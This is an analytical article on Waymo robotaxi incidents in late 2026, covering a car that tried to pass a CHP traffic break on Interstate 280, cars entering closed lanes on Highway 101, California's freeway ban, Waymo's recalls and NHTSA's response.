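The California Highway Patrol was using a traffic break to clear debris from the northbound freeway near John Daly Boulevard. In a traffic break, patrol cars move to the front of the traffic, swerve between lanes to slow it down and then hold it behind them so that someone can remove the hazard from an empty road. Potter calls this a routine manoeuvre in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

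Someone in the first row of traffic filmed the Waymo. In Potter's account, it approached the line of stopped cars, edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and paused. A patrol car swerved into the gap, and the Waymo went back into the queue.

Other descriptions of the video make the car sound more reckless. In *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, Maxwell (2026) wrote that it sped past traffic, came dangerously close to a patrol car and at one point used its turn signal. Rivers reported that it drove briefly onto the shoulder. The car may have arrived fast and then slowed down, in which case the accounts describe different moments. They agree that it tried to pass, and the highway patrol confirmed that several officers had used their cars to stop it.

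An automated driving system (ADS) has few cues for recognizing a traffic break. There are no cones or signs, and nobody is standing in the road directing traffic. The patrol cars fill only some of the lanes at any moment, and the lane beside them may be clear for a long way. The ADS has to infer from the patrol cars' movements that they are closing every lane.

Much of normal driving practice would lead to the wrong response here. Drivers overtake a slow car when the next lane is free, and California law requires them to move away from a patrol car stopped with its lights flashing, or to slow down. The best clue may have been that the other drivers had all stayed back.

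Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, asked whether a Waymo recognises police only when their lights are flashing. Waymo does not seem to have said whether the car identified the patrol cars. Better detection would help if the car missed them, but not if it detected them and misread what the police were doing.

If the Waymo had got through, it would have driven towards the debris and anyone on foot clearing it. The highway patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. California's rule that companies must answer emergency crews within 30 seconds would have helped little, because an officer swerving across a freeway to block a car cannot make a call.

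### The closed lanes on Highway 101

In the second incident, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The DMV said such zones contained workers, vehicles and equipment. Waymo said nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

Rivers reported that Waymo's recall documents listed 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes, eight between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November.

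The date of the Burlingame incident is uncertain. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates it to 5 November and the traffic break to 6 November. But the three cars' entry into the closure near Burlingame could be the three incidents that Waymo dated to 9 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, says the cars entered the closure "last week", which fits 9 November better.

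The date affects how Waymo's conduct looks. If the cars entered the closure on 9 November, the DMV acted within two days. If they entered it on 5 November, Waymo kept its cars on freeways afterwards, and three more entered closed lanes four days later.

Barmann's article also conflates the Burlingame incident with the passenger video from May, in which a Waymo drove through cones on the same highway. The two events were about six months apart, with new software released in between.

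### What California ordered, and why

The DMV's order took effect on 11 November, but the public learned of it only on 17 November. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order changed two of Waymo's permits, one for carrying the public and one for testing without a driver. Waymo could keep running driverless cars on ordinary streets, and said it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

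The legal ground for the order was "imminent hazard", which allows the department to restrict a permit immediately. News reports differed on what the hazard was. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) attributed the order to the car that tried to pass the highway patrol, while CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributed it to the construction zones.

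CBS News's account is closer to the department's own explanation. Jonathan Groveman, a DMV spokesman, told KQED that the department had found an imminent hazard "due to recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". He said the traffic break "also contributed" to the order. On that wording, the formal finding rests on the construction zones, and the Interstate 280 video, which had drawn more than three million views, was supporting evidence. The department also said that the new incidents had happened despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed similar ones on 18 May.

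Waymo said the restriction followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters on U.S. 101" and did not mention the traffic break. That matches the formal finding, but before the DMV lifts the order, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (the conditions they are built to drive in), as well as construction zones. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) reports the same requirements.

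A fix for cones alone should therefore not be enough. The department has not published a test, a pass mark or a timetable, so it will have to judge the evidence case by case. It can then ask about traffic breaks or any other problem that emerges, which a fixed list of tests would not allow. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Waymo has met the conditions or only satisfied the officials who reviewed its submission.

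The order was also fairly restrained, removing the cars only from the roads where the problem had occurred. The department might have gone further after Waymo announced its November recalls, because state rules also let it suspend cars with an open federal recall of their ADS. There is no sign that it has done so.

### The nationwide pause

California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo voluntarily extended the restriction to its other markets, saying it wanted to evaluate its performance. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), the company had been offering freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. These were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) gives the total as 15 cities, probably because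 some areas contain more than one.

Pausing everywhere made sense if the cars in Phoenix and Miami ran much the same software as those in California. They would have mishandled a lane closure in Arizona in the same way, and six such incidents had already happened there in April. Waymo also had a practical reason to act first, since another state could have followed California's example.

The pause lengthened trips that would normally use a freeway and stopped rides between San Francisco and its airport for the second time in 2026. It did not affect most of Waymo's business, and the company said it was still providing more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

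On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, one of which formalized its freeway pause, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Each recall covered 4,488 vehicles, which appears to be the whole driverless fleet. Waymo had no final remedy for the closed-lane problem, so it kept the cars off freeways as an interim measure.

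Rivers compares this with the flood recall, in which Waymo also restricted its cars while it worked on a fix. The freeway restriction should be much more dependable, because cars can use their maps to avoid freeways, whereas the flood measures worked only if Waymo knew where the water would be. At the end of November Waymo was still working on the freeway software, and neither it nor the DMV appears to have given a date for the cars' return.

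### Why the June software did not prevent this

Waymo had designed its June software to better handle freeway construction zones and emergency vehicles in them. Barmann reported that when the cars returned to freeways in late July, the company said the improvements included "advanced scene recognition". About two months later, Waymo cars were again driving into closed lanes.

Waymo reported 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, similar to the 13 it reported in the 38 days to 18 May. The software may still have made a difference. Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, and it has not published its freeway mileage for either period. If its cars drove several times as far in the autumn, the rate per mile fell. Even so, 11 incidents are too many for Waymo's description of the episodes as "largely isolated", and the DMV's word "recurring" is more accurate.

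Nobody outside Waymo and the regulators can yet say why the cars failed. At least four explanations fit the public facts, and more than one could be true.

| Possible explanation | What supports it | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The June software helped, but not enough | Cars were entering closed lanes again by October | Incidents per freeway mile before and after June |
| A later software release weakened it | Waymo's 2025 school-bus fault began with a new release, and the incidents in the recall start two months after freeway rides resumed | The software version in each car |
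| The autumn closures were of a different kind | Waymo described the new defect in terms of closed freeway lanes, which need not be construction zones | A description of each closure |
| Some of the cars never had the June remedy | The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall also covers the sixth | The generation of each car |

Waymo reopened freeway rides gradually, starting with some users in Phoenix, so fewer cars would have met a closure in August and September. This may explain the gap in those months more simply than the second explanation does. The fourth explanation would reflect best on the June software but worst on Waymo's management, because it would mean that the company had put a newer system on freeways without making sure that it handled a known problem.

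As part of its June remedy, Waymo had promised a better response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. That improvement probably did not apply during the traffic break, because the highway patrol was clearing debris and there is no indication of a construction zone at that spot. The incident suggests that the remedy was too narrow, since police also stop freeway traffic for debris and crashes, but it does not show that this part of the remedy failed.

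### The recall over hand signals

Waymo's other recall of 20 November is more directly relevant to Morrison's letter. The company recalled the same 4,488 vehicles because they might not stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, says the vehicles had trouble with manually controlled junctions, where an officer's instructions replace the normal rules. According to Rivers, Waymo fixed the problem with new software before it filed the recall.

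The recall appears to be Waymo's first for a failure to obey first responders. Its July recall was about a different problem and mentioned emergency vehicles only as an additional improvement. In the new recall, Waymo told NHTSA that disobeying an officer's signal was a safety defect in its cars, which makes it much harder for the company to dismiss similar complaints from cities as misunderstandings.

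Police in Austin had complained about hand signals long before the recall. But on the night of the shooting there, the cars would not go when firefighters waved them forward, which was the reverse of the problem in the recall. Software that keeps a car stopped when an officer raises a hand does not help an ambulance stuck behind a stopped car, and it could make that problem worse if it works by making the cars more hesitant around people in the road. It is not clear from the news reports whether the new software also helps cars obey a signal to proceed.

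The words "stay stopped" also recall the school-bus fault of 2025, in which cars stopped correctly and then drove on because their software calculated that they were in the way. Something similar may have happened at junctions, for example if a car stopped for an officer and then set off when the light turned green. This is a guess, but it would be worth NHTSA investigating, because a shared cause would call for a broader fix than two separate recalls.

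It is also unknown whether Morrison's letter led to this recall. Waymo announced the recall four and a half months after the letter, and his examples did not include hand signals. The company may have raised the subject in its talks with NHTSA over the summer, or found the fault in its own records.

### What NHTSA did after July

Morrison warned in July that defect investigations might follow his call to action. As of early December, the agency does not appear to have announced a defect investigation into interference with first responders, or a formal demand for information about it. It also does not seem to have published what companies promised in their July meetings. The agency may have asked Waymo questions privately before the November recalls, as it did with Zoox in the summer.

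NHTSA opened one formal inquiry into Waymo in November, but it concerned school buses and was not a response to the July letter about emergency crews. The inquiry, a recall query opened on 6 November, covered 2,895 vehicles and was meant to examine whether Waymo's December 2025 recall had stopped its cars from passing school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported the query three days later.

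The query still matters for first responders because it tests whether a software recall reliably changes how a robotaxi behaves. Waymo said every affected car had the fix by 17 November 2025. The agency found that most of the reported incidents came after that date, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

This shows that the fix was incomplete, though it may still have helped. The faulty software had reached most of the fleet only in mid-September 2025, about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If the rate of incidents had stayed the same, roughly 85% of them would have fallen after the fix because that period was longer. A bare majority after the fix could therefore be consistent with an improvement. NHTSA will need the number of school buses the cars met in each period to judge whether the fix helped. It aims to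 finish such queries within eight months, which would be early July 2027.

NHTSA also scheduled its annual research meeting in Washington for 1 and 2 December. Morrison had said in July that the first morning would cover research on automated vehicles and that an afternoon workshop would help the agency develop its new guidance. The planned guidance topics included interactions with emergency responders. No detailed public account of the workshop seems to have appeared by 5 December, so it is unclear whether officials proposed a draft chapter, reported on the company meetings or mentioned the events in California.

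NHTSA and California responded very differently, partly because their legal powers differ. The DMV issues Waymo's permits and could restrict them within days. NHTSA had no permit to restrict, and its quickest formal tool was a recall, which Waymo itself started nine days after the state's order took effect. However, federal law allowed the agency to open a preliminary evaluation into the obstruction of first responders at any time after 8 July. While it waited, it lacked data that probably only a formal demand would produce.

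### Whether the cars are getting better

The Interstate 280 case is the best-documented conflict between a robotaxi and emergency personnel since August. The hand-signal recall implies that there were others, but news reports on the recall do not include their number or locations. No blocked ambulance or fire engine from these months has become as well known as the cases in Austin and Dallas. The cars may have improved, or there may have been nobody filming, since most of the earlier cases became public through a bystander's video, a body camera or a city hearing.

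Fire and police departments could settle the question with regular counts, but none seems to have published figures that allow a comparison of the months before and after July. San Francisco's fire department made such a count in 2023, and a count for the same months of 2026 would be informative even without mileage data. California's new notices of noncompliance might eventually provide the missing figures, because police can issue them for cars that enter emergency scenes. However, police do not always do so. Potter found no report of a citation for the car on Interstate 280, even though several officers had watched it try to pass them.

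The closest thing to a public series is San Francisco's record of parking tickets, and its raw counts can mislead. Maxwell reported that Waymo received 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026. That is about 80% more per day. But Waymo's national ridership had roughly doubled over the year to spring 2026, so the number of tickets per ride may not have risen. The most common violation, about a quarter of the total, was taking up a space reserved for vehicles such as tour buses, which is little evidence of how the cars behave around ambulances.

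Waymo's growth will make the same problem more pressing for emergency crews. In October the company was reported to be planning to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 within 14 months. With five times as many cars on similar streets, each car would have to obstruct crews 80% less often for the total number of incidents to stay the same.
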